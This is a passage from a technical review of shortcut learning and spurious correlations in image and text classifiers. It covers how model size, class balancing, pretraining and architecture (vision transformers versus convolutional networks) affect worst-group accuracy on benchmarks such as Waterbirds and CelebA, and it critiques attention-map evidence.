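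*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares two ResNet-18s trained to tell dogs from cats in data with a shortcut. The one with random starting weights relied on the shortcut, while the one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. Starting features can therefore matter even when the number of parameters doesn't change, although this is a favourable case for pretraining because ImageNet contains many dogs and cats.

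*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) defines a stronger pretrained model partly as one whose starting features better separate the core feature from the group. This is an assumption of the theory, so it isn't evidence that larger models have such features.

Pham and colleagues call their rerun of the 2020 set-ups, described earlier, "varying last-layer width", but the name fits only the Waterbirds half. There, worst-group error levelled off at about 50 percent as they added random features to a fixed ResNet-18. Error did fall when they replaced the ResNet-18 with a deeper pretrained network and fine-tuned it, apparently because better features helped where more combinations of the same 512 outputs did not. For the lipstick task, they write in the text that error fell slightly as width increased, but in the caption of their graphs that it barely changed.

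### The size of the gain

Pham and colleagues report that the pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error on Waterbirds "approximately 18.39%" lower than that of the pretrained ResNet-18. They don't specify whether this is a relative reduction or a reduction in percentage points. Elsewhere they give a worst-group accuracy of 39.5 percent for ordinary training on Waterbirds, without naming the network. If that network were the ResNet-18, its error would be 60.5 percent, and the ResNet-152's error would be 49.4 percent after a relative reduction or 42.1 percent after a reduction in points. The larger network had the lower error in either case, but the gap may not be 18 points.

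Under either reading, a larger network would recover only part of what group labels can provide. Pham and colleagues set their own results for ordinary training beside the 2019 results for group DRO:

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA hair colour | 58.4% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 77.7% |

The two columns come from different training set-ups, so the gaps are approximate. The Waterbirds gap is probably too wide, since 39.5 percent is far below the 60.0 percent that the 2019 study itself measured with ordinary training. Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO to anyone with group labels and a larger pretrained model to anyone without them.

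### Class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues re-examined the effect of model size in 2024 with newer networks, and suspected that unequal class sizes had hidden some of the benefit of scale. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, people without blond hair outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1 in CelebA, and non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost 8 to 1 in CivilComments. The three classes in MultiNLI are already equal in size. Class balancing needs only the class labels, which every supervised training set has.

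They compared three standard methods:

- **Subsetting** randomly removes examples from the larger classes, once and before training, until every class is as small as the smallest.
- **Upsampling** keeps all the data but draws each class equally often, so examples from the smaller class recur more frequently.
- **Upweighting** also keeps all the data and multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes. On average over random draws, this is the same objective as upsampling.

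They added a fourth, mixture balancing, which removes part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller class to make up the remaining difference. The effect of removing data is clearest in the group counts for Waterbirds. The counts in the last two rows are averages under random removal.

| Training images | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
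| Full dataset | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Mixture, landbirds cut to 2:1 | 2,115 | 111 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Subsetting | 1,057 | 56 | 56 | 1,057 |

On Waterbirds, subsetting equalizes the class sizes but leaves the spurious correlation in place, because 95 percent of the birds in each class still have the matching background. Subsetting also removes more than two thirds of the scarce landbirds on water, and LaBonte and colleagues give this as the reason it lowered WGA. In CelebA, the larger class contains about as many men as women, so subsetting removes examples only from large groups. It keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9 to 2.9 percent.

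The best method differed between datasets. For the largest networks, mixture balancing at 2:1 gave a WGA of 81.1 percent on Waterbirds, subsetting gave 74.1 percent on CelebA, and mixture balancing at 3:1 gave 77.6 percent on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues chose these methods using a validation set with group labels. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices on all three datasets.

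### The late collapse of upsampling

On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting raised WGA at first, but WGA then fell as training continued and could end up no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe this happens because the network overfits the minority group within the smaller class.

Suppose an epoch of upsampled training on CelebA draws as many images as the dataset contains, half of them showing blond people. Over 20 epochs, each blond image then appears about 67 times and each other image about 12 times. The network trains repeatedly on the same 1,387 photographs of blond men, and can fit each one by its details without learning to recognize blond hair on men in general.

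A related explanation is that the effect of loss weights fades, as described earlier, so the network would end up close to the solution that unweighted training reaches. LaBonte and colleagues didn't test either mechanism directly, but mixture balancing, which repeats the smaller class less often, greatly reduced the collapse.

Their training schedule made the problem easier to see. They never stopped early, and they trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual. They note that well-tuned early stopping seems to reduce the collapse.

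Balancing the groups by upsampling or upweighting doesn't prevent the late drop in WGA. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis by one of LaBonte's co-authors, reports that WGA still fell sharply late in training for a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and a pretrained BERT-Base on CivilComments. The failure of group reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 is therefore not limited to small networks that start from random weights.

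### Scaling with and without class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and three of Swin on the image tasks, and five sizes of BERT on the text tasks. The networks ranged from 3.4 million to 109 million parameters. All the image networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so the larger ones hadn't seen more images. The team trained each network three times to a very low training loss, about 0.0001 for the largest ConvNeXt-V2 on Waterbirds.

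With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had higher WGA. LaBonte and colleagues report gains of up to 12 percent for models that reached zero training error and up to 40 percent for models that didn't. The 12 percent is in percentage points, since Zhang's thesis shows WGA on Waterbirds with mixture balancing rising 11.9 points, from 69.2 percent for ConvNeXt-V2 Atto to 81.1 percent for ConvNeXt-V2 Base. The 40 percent, presumably also in points, was for BERT on MultiNLI, where no size of BERT reached zero training error.

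Without class balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy (WGA) stayed level or fell as the models grew. Training accuracy rose with size in every case, so a practitioner who tracked only that would not notice the problem.

Performance on the image tasks, Waterbirds and CelebA, kept improving well past the point where training error reached zero. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, the reweighted models that fitted all the data did worst.

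On CivilComments, by contrast, WGA fell slightly once the models reached zero training error, even with balancing. Unsuitable balancing also caused its largest losses on this dataset. LaBonte and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that Waterbirds and CelebA may have a more favourable spurious-core information ratio. In the 2020 simulations, increasing model size did harm only when the core feature was at least as noisy as the spurious one. CivilComments may meet this condition, because people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, while a mention of religion is easy to detect. The large difference in class sizes could also contribute, since upsampling then repeats each toxic comment more often. Both explanations are guesses, as no one has measured the ratio on these datasets.

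Zhang summarises the same work more favourably, reporting a gain of up to 12 percent on CivilComments from BERT Small to BERT Base. Both accounts could be true if most of that gain came before the models reached zero training error. The thesis reuses the 2024 scaling graphs, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

### Comparing the two studies

| | Pham and colleagues (2021) | LaBonte and colleagues (2024) |
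|---|---|---|
| Image networks | ResNet, VGG, MobileNetV2 | ConvNeXt-V2, Swin, ResNet |
| Training of image networks | Stochastic gradient descent, batches of 128 | AdamW, batches of 32 |
| Class balancing | None | Several methods, and none |
| Waterbirds, larger models | Better | Better with suitable balancing |
| CelebA hair colour, larger models | About the same | ConvNeXt-V2 better with suitable balancing, ResNet about the same |
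| MultiNLI, larger models | Better | Better |
| CivilComments, larger models | No experiment | Slightly worse after zero training error |

The studies agree most closely on MultiNLI, where the classes are already the same size and class balancing makes no difference. To find out how much class balancing explains the studies' differences on Waterbirds and CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet series on both datasets with and without it, using their own training settings.

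On Waterbirds, class balancing made the trend in WGA with model size much more favourable. On CelebA, it raised the WGA of every ResNet considerably but left the trend almost flat. This increase fits Seo and Han's rescaling results, since class balancing directly corrects the tendency to predict "blond" too rarely. But this correction can't explain why ConvNeXt-V2 gained from scale on CelebA when ResNet did not. The two families differ in pretraining as well as architecture, since ConvNeXt-V2 also learned to fill in masked parts of images.

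LaBonte and colleagues say the 2021 conclusions may be "overly pessimistic" because the classes were not balanced in training. On Waterbirds, though, Pham and colleagues had found that performance improved steadily with model size even without class balancing, while in the 2024 experiments larger models brought little or no benefit without it. Differences in networks, optimizers and learning rates could all contribute to this discrepancy. Both studies also used the same learning rate for every model size within a series, and a rate that suits a small network may not suit a large one.

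A practitioner without group labels can reasonably prefer a larger pretrained network on tasks like Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The case is weaker for CelebA and weaker still for CivilComments. If the classes differ in size, the balancing method deserves as much attention as the choice of network, because a poor method can cancel the benefit of a larger network.

### Size comparisons from 2025 and 2026

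Newer comparisons include much larger networks, but many vary the pretraining data along with the size. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers models pretrained on images with text. One of its tests is UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two spurious features, the background and a second object. Larger models tended to be more accurate on pictures in which both spurious features agreed with the label (rank correlation between size and accuracy of 0.52), but this tendency was much weaker when both conflicted with it (0.16). The amount of training data correlated with accuracy in every subgroup.

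*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. The largest models had high overall accuracy but still made errors because of the background. Models trained on more carefully selected data relied on the background less.

Results within a single family are more favourable to larger models. For DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained on images without labels, *$A^2$* (2026) reports that WGA on Waterbirds rises from 72.7 percent at 21 million parameters to 92.8 percent at 1.1 billion. Cropping the pictures to their centre, where the bird usually is, raised the smallest model's WGA to 78.7 percent, so some of its disadvantage came from the background.

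Outside image classification, *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports on models that score answers to questions about images. Accuracy rose with model size between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but models of every size did poorly on the hardest shifts between training and test data.

### What base WGA leaves unknown about the features

Pham et al. and LaBonte et al. both measured base WGA, the worst-group accuracy of the network as trained. A rise in base WGA could mean that larger networks encode the core feature better, that their final layers give the spurious feature less weight, or both.

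The score model used earlier shows how different these cases can be. Without correction, its worst-group accuracy depends only on $\mu - b$, where $\mu$ measures how clearly the score separates the birds and $b$ how strongly it follows the background. The gain from 69 to 81 percent that Zhang reports corresponds to a rise in $\mu - b$ from 0.50 to 0.88, which could come about in either of these invented ways:

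| | Small network | Large network, clearer bird signal | Large network, weaker background signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 1.50 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| $b$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Base WGA | 69% | 81% | 81% |
| Accuracy in every group, one threshold per background | 93% | 97% | 93% |

The two large networks have the same base WGA, but only one separates the birds better than the small network does. The flat trends on CelebA are just as ambiguous, because heavier reliance on gender could offset better encoding.

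In the 2024 rerun, LaBonte and colleagues also froze the pretrained ResNets and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds, which comes closer to measuring the features than fine-tuning the whole network does. With class balancing, WGA again rose more clearly with size. Fine-tuning can't have caused this, since the features never changed, so the larger ResNets probably started with features that a linear layer could use better. But the new layer still learned from data in which 95 percent of the backgrounds matched the bird's class, and its inputs grew from 512 to 2,048 numbers between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Retraining the last layer on group-balanced images would remove the background correlation but not the difference in input size.

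LaBonte and colleagues did examine the representations of fine-tuned networks in another way. Within each class, they compared how widely the two groups' representations spread along their direction of greatest variance:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group of class } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group of class } y)}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of a group's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the group varies most. The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run, except for one class in a single CelebA run. Minority examples were therefore more spread out, which could make them harder to classify. Small samples may explain part of this, since the largest eigenvalue tends to come out too high when a group has only 56 images and the representation has hundreds of coordinates.

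Zhang writes that the difference in spread becomes more pronounced in larger models. But the graphs in both works cover only one network size per dataset (ConvNeXt-V2 Nano for images and BERT Small for text), so they can't show how the spread changes with model size.

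## Vision transformers against convolutional networks

In 2022, the evidence seemed to favour vision transformers. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned six transformers and six convolutional networks on Waterbirds and CelebA with ordinary training. Three of each were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and three on the smaller ImageNet-1k. Ghosal and colleagues also measured how often a network's prediction stayed the same when the background behind a bird changed.

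| Network | Pretraining | Parameters, in millions | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds WGA | Same answer after background swap | CelebA WGA (grey hair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 86.1 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k | 21.8 | 96.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | ImageNet-21k | 5.6 | 89.5% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 84.6% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | 211 | 94.9% | 80.5% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
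| BiT-M-R101x1 | ImageNet-21k | 42.5 | 94.1% | 77.5% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | ImageNet-21k | 23.5 | 92.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 86.1 | 85.9% | 44.6% | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 21.8 | 84.5% | 46.7% | 74.3% | 87.1% |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | ImageNet-1k | 5.6 | 83.4% | 41.8% | 71.1% | 85.7% |
| BiT-S-R50x3 | ImageNet-1k | 211 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 77.8% | 88.3% |
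| BiT-S-R101x1 | ImageNet-1k | 42.5 | 87.3% | 64.9% | 80.8% | 90.2% |
| BiT-S-R50x1 | ImageNet-1k | 23.5 | 86.3% | 63.5% | 78.7% | 90.9% |

The M and S in the BiT names refer to the pretraining set, not the size of the network. The Waterbirds averages seem to be plain averages over the test images, since all the ImageNet-1k networks score well below the 95 percent that the background-only classifier gets in-distribution.

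After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 had a worst-group accuracy 8.8 points higher than BiT-M-R50x3, which has more than twice as many parameters. This gap is much larger than the spread between runs, which was at most 2 points. After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, every BiT network beat every DeiT by at least 13 points. The Small transformers and R50x1 are the most closely matched in size. The transformer was 10 points ahead with ImageNet-21k and 17 points behind with ImageNet-1k.

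The effect of size also depended on the pretraining set. Worst-group accuracy rose with size in both families after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but the largest ImageNet-1k network was not the best in either family. DeiT-S/16 scored 2 points higher than DeiT-B/16. Going from 50 to 101 layers helped BiT-S slightly, but tripling its width produced the worst of the three BiT-S networks, BiT-S-R50x3. Ghosal and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for these results, so the exact order is uncertain.

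### CelebA

In the grey-hair task on CelebA, men make up 3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training data. The pattern resembled that on Waterbirds, but the differences were smaller. Among the networks of about 22 million parameters, the transformer was about 4 points ahead with ImageNet-21k and about 4 points behind with ImageNet-1k.

More pretraining data did not clearly help the convolutional networks here. Ghosal and colleagues call the benefit for BiT marginal, citing a gain of 1.5 points for R50x3, but worst-group accuracy for R50x1 fell from 90.9 to 87.7 percent. They also report 84.6 percent for ViT-Ti/16 in one table and 88.6 in another, with a spread of 3.9 points between runs. Differences of a few points on this task are therefore weak evidence about architecture.

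### Swapping the background

For the background test, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each cut-out bird onto one water background and one land background. Among the pairs in which the network classified one image correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer for the other. A network that relied only on the bird would always give the same answer for both.

ViT-B/16 gave the same prediction in 93.9 percent of these pairs and BiT-M-R50x3 in 92.9 percent. This gap is 1 point, compared with 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy. The swap test averages over all birds, most of which are landbirds, so it can hide poor performance on waterbirds on land. A network that classified every bird as a landbird would get a perfect score. The test used 11,788 pairs, which is the number of photographs in the whole Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, so it probably included birds from the networks' training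 data, which would raise the scores.

The architectures differed more clearly when Ghosal and colleagues removed 90 percent of the training waterbirds on land, leaving about five. BiT-M-R50x1 fell nearly to chance, while ViT-S/16 declined less. They concluded that the transformers' advantage came from learning more from the few exceptions in the training data.

They also showed the networks land and water scenes without a bird and checked whether the networks' confidence distinguished these from real test images. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, ViT-B/16 scored 91.0 and BiT-M-R50x3 scored 59.0. The convolutional network could evidently be about as confident on scenery alone as on a picture of a bird. In the corresponding CelebA test, which used pictures of bald men, the scores were much closer, at 88.4 and 85.3.

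### Differences in training

Ghosal and colleagues matched the pretraining data within each half of their comparison, but they fine-tuned the two kinds of network differently:

| Fine-tuning on Waterbirds | ViT and DeiT | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Image resolution | 384 by 384 pixels | Not stated |
| Initial learning rate | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Images per update | 512 | 512 |
| Updates | 1,000 for Tiny and Small, 2,000 for Base | 500 |
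| Passes through the training data | About 107 or 214 | About 53 |

Any of these differences could affect worst-group accuracy. A 384-pixel image has almost three times as many pixels as one at the common size of 224, so it shows the bird in more detail. Longer training can also help. For ViT-S/16, Ghosal and colleagues found that average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, while accuracy on minority examples rose until about epoch 50. The BiT networks trained for about 50 epochs but may need more, especially at a lower learning rate.

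The Base transformer also trained for twice as many updates as the smaller ones, so its lead of about 4 points over ViT-S/16 can't be attributed to size alone.

The effect of pretraining data is also hard to isolate for the transformers, because ViT and DeiT differ in both pretraining data and augmentation. On Waterbirds, the ViTs had worst-group accuracy 30 to 45 points higher than DeiTs of the same size. For the BiT networks, the larger pretraining set raised it by 12 to 20 points.

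### A convolutional network that matches ViT-B/16

Izmailov and colleagues soon found a convolutional network that did about as well as the best transformer. They fine-tuned a ConvNeXt Large that had been trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k. With 224-pixel images, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 89.3 percent for ViT-B/16. Self-attention is therefore not necessary for this level of accuracy on the benchmark.

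ConvNeXt Large has about 198 million parameters, more than twice as many as ViT-B/16, so the two aren't matched in size. It is better compared with BiT-M-R50x3, another convolutional network of about 200 million parameters with the larger pretraining set. ConvNeXt Large did 8 points better than BiT-M-R50x3, which is almost the same as ViT-B/16's lead over that network. The different fine-tuning could explain part of this gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat BiT as representative of convolutional networks in general.

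Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and similar series on three other image datasets. They saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks in worst-group accuracy, either for the base models or after deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a new final layer. With DFR, ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

This comparison may be biased against transformers because the default settings came from earlier work on ResNets and suited some transformers badly. Izmailov and colleagues expected tuning to help the transformers most. Their observation also comes from looking at plots of many different networks, so it doesn't rule out a difference of a few points between well-matched pairs.

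### A matched comparison on other tests

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* how much such differences in training can matter. They objected to earlier comparisons of a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B more than three times its size, so they trained a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters and a DeiT-S with about 22 million, both on ImageNet-1k alone for 100 epochs. On ordinary ImageNet images, the ResNet-50 reached 76.9 percent accuracy and the DeiT-S 76.8 percent.

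They then trained the ResNet with parts of the transformer's recipe to see which gaps would disappear. On images with misleading texture patches pasted onto them, the ResNet-50 classified 19.7 percent correctly and the transformer, DeiT-S, 47.7 percent. DeiT-S had trained with strong augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. When the ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and a second augmentation method, it reached 52.4 percent, so the transformer's apparent advantage on this test had come from its training.

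The result was similar for adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to the pixels to cause errors. After both networks trained on attacked images, DeiT-S classified 40.3 percent correctly under attack and the ResNet-50 classified 32.3 percent correctly. Replacing the ResNet's activation function with the smoother one used in DeiT-S raised its accuracy to 40.3 percent as well.

Matching the recipes did not remove the gap on three other tests. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs, ImageNet-C contains images with noise, blur and other corruptions, and Stylized-ImageNet removes the local texture of objects but keeps their shape.

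| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-101, 300 epochs | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8 | 11.9% |
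| DeiT-S, 300 epochs | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8 | 15.1% |

Copying the DeiT recipe unchanged helped the ResNet little, partly because the AdamW optimizer suited it badly. The best recipe kept the ResNet's usual optimizer and added a smoother learning-rate schedule and two kinds of augmentation. It closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and slightly more than half on the other two tests. Bai and colleagues call the recipe's effect subtle, which seems too weak a word for changes of this size. The transformer is still ahead, but the gap on ImageNet-A narrows further when DeiT-S trains for longer and is compared with a larger ResNet of similar accuracy.

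Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to the transformer's self-attention-like architecture, while *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) credits several other parts of its design. None of the three tests measures accuracy on minority groups under a spurious correlation, so the results don't directly apply to Waterbirds. The same method can still be used there, by matching model size and pretraining data and then training each architecture with a recipe that suits it.

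### Equal tuning on Waterbirds

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, came closer to this standard on Waterbirds. They mainly studied attacks that reveal whether an image was in a network's training data, but they also compared the accuracy of eight architectures. All eight had 20 to 30 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. They searched the same grid of training settings for each architecture and averaged the results over 16 runs.

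| Convolutional network | WGA | Transformer | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.4 ± 0.4 | ViT-S | 43.7 ± 0.6 |
| BiT-S | 42.4 ± 0.9 | Hiera-T | 43.6 ± 0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.7 ± 1.0 | DeiT3-S | 51.5 ± 0.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 51.9 ± 1.4 | Swin-T | 52.1 ± 1.3 |

The best convolutional network and the best transformer both reached about 52 percent. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2-T, both convolutional, differ by more than 17 points, which is almost as large as the widest gap in the table. Zhang and colleagues report consistent results for CelebA. The specific network therefore seems to matter more than whether it is convolutional or a transformer.

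Pretraining also mattered. According to Zhang and colleagues, ViT-S and DeiT3-S have the same architecture but differ in how they were optimized during pretraining. DeiT3-S did almost 8 points better. BiT-S was about equal to ViT-S but 9 points worse than DeiT3-S, so the result of comparing it with a transformer depended on which of the two was used.

All the accuracies are low because the privacy attack requires each network to train on a random half of the data, so each saw about 28 waterbirds on land instead of 56. Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent overfitting, and training accuracy ended between 96.7 and 98.4 percent. Since the exceptions make up 5 percent of the data, the networks probably hadn't fitted all of them. Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, had trained all but the smallest of their ImageNet-21k networks to 100 percent training accuracy.

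The 2022 claim that vision transformers are more robust was about networks with large-scale pretraining. Zhang and colleagues present their result as a correction of that claim, but all eight of their networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Their result instead contradicts the other 2022 finding, that transformers pretrained on the smaller dataset did much worse than convolutional networks. In 2022, BiT-S-R50x1 was 17 points ahead of DeiT-S/16, whereas in 2025 BiT-S was 9 points behind DeiT3-S. An equally careful comparison of ImageNet-21k networks would test the claim in favour of transformers.

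They also question the 2022 tuning, because their own DeiT-S had a worst-group accuracy 4.7 points higher. But the network in their results is DeiT3-S, a later version with a revised pretraining recipe, so better tuning may not explain the difference. They further object that DeiT was pretrained with elaborate augmentation and BiT was not. This may be unfair to BiT, but it can't easily explain the 2022 ImageNet-1k results, where BiT did better.

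### Artificial shortcuts in small images

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested shortcuts that hold for every training image, unlike the one in Waterbirds, where some birds appear on the wrong background. They used four datasets of small images with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and objects (CIFAR-10). They placed a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in every image, at a position that depended on the class. The square covers only about 2 percent of the image, but its position alone is enough to identify the class.

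They trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every input pixel to every unit in the first layer. Each network then classified one test set with the squares and one without. The drop in accuracy between the two sets measures how much the network relied on the squares.

Accuracy was nearly perfect with the squares and much lower without them. On all four datasets, the drop was largest for the transformers, followed by the MLPs and then the convolutional networks. The increases in test loss followed the same order. Suhail and Sethi also generated images from the trained networks to see what they had stored. The images from the convolutional networks kept recognizable shapes, while those from the transformers were distorted and dominated by traces of the squares.

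The design may favour convolutional networks because the shortcut is the position of a square. A convolutional network that averages over all positions largely discards this information, while a transformer's position vectors and an MLP's separate weights for each pixel make it easy to read. The architectures could rank differently with a shortcut based on colour or texture.

The training settings may also have contributed. Higher learning rates increased reliance on the square in every architecture, and longer training did too. Suhail and Sethi don't report the sizes of their networks or the learning rate for each architecture, so it's unclear whether either was the same across architectures.

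Their result also provides little evidence about the lead of the ImageNet-21k transformers on Waterbirds. Ghosal and colleagues attributed that lead to better learning from the exceptions, and a training set in which the shortcut always works has no exceptions.

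## Whether self-attention explains the difference

Ghosal and colleagues attribute much of the transformers' robustness to global attention. They argue that letting every patch attend to every other patch helps the network find the parts of the image that define the label and ignore the background. Their evidence is a set of attention maps and an experiment that restricts attention to nearby patches. Both use only ViT-B/16, so neither compares a transformer with a convolutional network.

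### Self-attention and attention rollout

In self-attention, the network computes three vectors for each patch $i$, called its query $q_i$, key $k_i$ and value $v_i$. It then updates the patch with a weighted sum of all the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l} e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1 for each patch. Patch $i$ "attends to" patch $j$ when $a_{ij}$ is large.

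The weights in one block don't show where information came from originally, because earlier blocks have already mixed the patches. Attention rollout estimates this by multiplying the weight matrices of successive blocks. In its usual form, it averages each block's weights over its parallel sets of attention (heads) to get a matrix $A_\ell$, and adds the identity matrix $I$ because each block also passes its input on unchanged:

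$$R = \tilde{A}_L\,\tilde{A}_{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of patch $i$'s final vector came from patch $j$ of the image.

### What the maps can show

Ghosal and colleagues computed attention rollout for a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. For each of the 576 patches, they marked the one, five or ten patches with the highest weights. Nearly all patches, wherever they were in the image, had their highest weights on the same few patches, which showed the bird's beak, claws and feathers. This was also true for an image of a waterbird on land, which a network that relied on the background would misclassify.

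Some of the agreement between patches probably comes from the method, because multiplying matrices whose rows sum to 1 tends to make the rows alike. Suppose an image has two patches, and in every block the first gives 90 percent of its weight to itself and the second gives 80 percent to itself. After 12 blocks, the number in ViT-B/16, rollout assigns the first patch 71 percent of the weight in its own row and 57 percent in the second patch's row. The second patch now seems to draw mostly on the first, although it attended mainly to itself in every block. This effect doesn't explain why the shared patches lie on the bird.

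Rollout also ignores the values $v_j$ and the feed-forward layers, so a large attention weight doesn't always mean a large effect on the prediction. Suppose the class token gives 80 percent of its weight to a waterbird and 20 percent to the land behind it. If the bird's values contribute +1 to the "waterbird" score and the land's values contribute −5, the score is $0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$, and the network predicts "landbird". The rollout map would mostly highlight the bird, even though the land caused the prediction.

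The main maps leave out the class token. Ghosal and colleagues also published attention maps for individual images, again for ViT-B/16. The most useful comparison would be with DeiT-B/16, which has the same attention mechanism but half the worst-group accuracy. If its maps also centred on the bird, they couldn't explain the difference in accuracy.

### Restricting attention at test time

In the second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues let each patch attend only to patches within a chosen distance. As they reduced the distance, worst-group accuracy fell steadily on both Waterbirds and CelebA, as did the share of predictions that stayed the same when the background changed. At a distance of 2, the network failed completely on the smallest group. They concluded that global attention is crucial to robustness.

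However, they fine-tuned the network with full attention and restricted it only at test time. If distance counts patches in each direction, a patch can attend to at most 25 of the 576 patches at a distance of 2. The remaining attention weights must still sum to 1, so if 90 percent of a patch's weight had gone to distant patches, nearby patches would now get ten times their usual weight. Later blocks would then receive vectors unlike those in training. The fall in accuracy may therefore result from this disruption.

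The restriction didn't apply to the class token, which could still attend to the whole image in every block. Information about the bird could therefore still reach the prediction directly, so lack of access to that information can't explain the failure.

The fall in consistency shows that the damaged network was not simply calling every bird a landbird. Such a network would fail on all waterbirds, but its answers would never change with the background. Consistency would fall if the network gave erratic answers or relied more on the background. Accuracy in the other three groups would help to distinguish these two cases, since greater reliance on the background should reduce accuracy in the majority groups only slightly, if at all.

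### An experiment that would decide the question

A fair test would give the network a chance to adapt to local attention:

1. Pretrain three ViTs on ImageNet-21k. In the first, patches attend to the whole image. In the second, they attend only to their neighbours. In the third, they attend to equally many patches scattered at random over the image.
2. Use the average of the patch vectors as the representation, so that no class token can carry information across the image.
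3. Fine-tune each network on Waterbirds with its restriction in place, tune the learning rate separately and repeat the runs.
4. Compare base WGA and DFR WGA among networks with similar in-distribution accuracy.

If the local network did worse than the random one, long-range attention would matter. If both did equally badly, the number of connections would be the more likely cause. Worst-group accuracy after deep feature reweighting (DFR WGA) would show whether any harm was in the representation or the final layer.

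Existing results make a strong version of the claim unlikely. ConvNeXt Large, which has no self-attention, came within half a point of ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds. Swin-T, which limits attention to local windows, had the highest worst-group accuracy of the eight networks in the equally tuned comparison by Zhang and colleagues, though by a negligible margin. However, Swin's later layers cover most of the image, so it isn't a purely local network.

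### Networks trained with other kinds of attention

The closest work to such an experiment changes how the network computes the weights, while every patch can still attend to the whole image. In standard attention, even an irrelevant patch gets a positive weight. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) subtract a second set of weights, which is largest where the match between query and key is worst:

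$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \max\left(a^{+}_{ij} - \alpha\,a^{-}_{ij},\ \epsilon\right)$$

Here $a^{+}$ is the standard weight, $a^{-}$ is the same weight computed with the sign of $q_i\cdot k_j$ reversed, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. The network learns $\alpha$, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ViT-S/16 networks from scratch on ImageNet-1k with standard attention, this inhibited attention, and differential attention. Differential attention subtracts one learned set of weights from another. They also trained a DeiT-S with and without inhibition.

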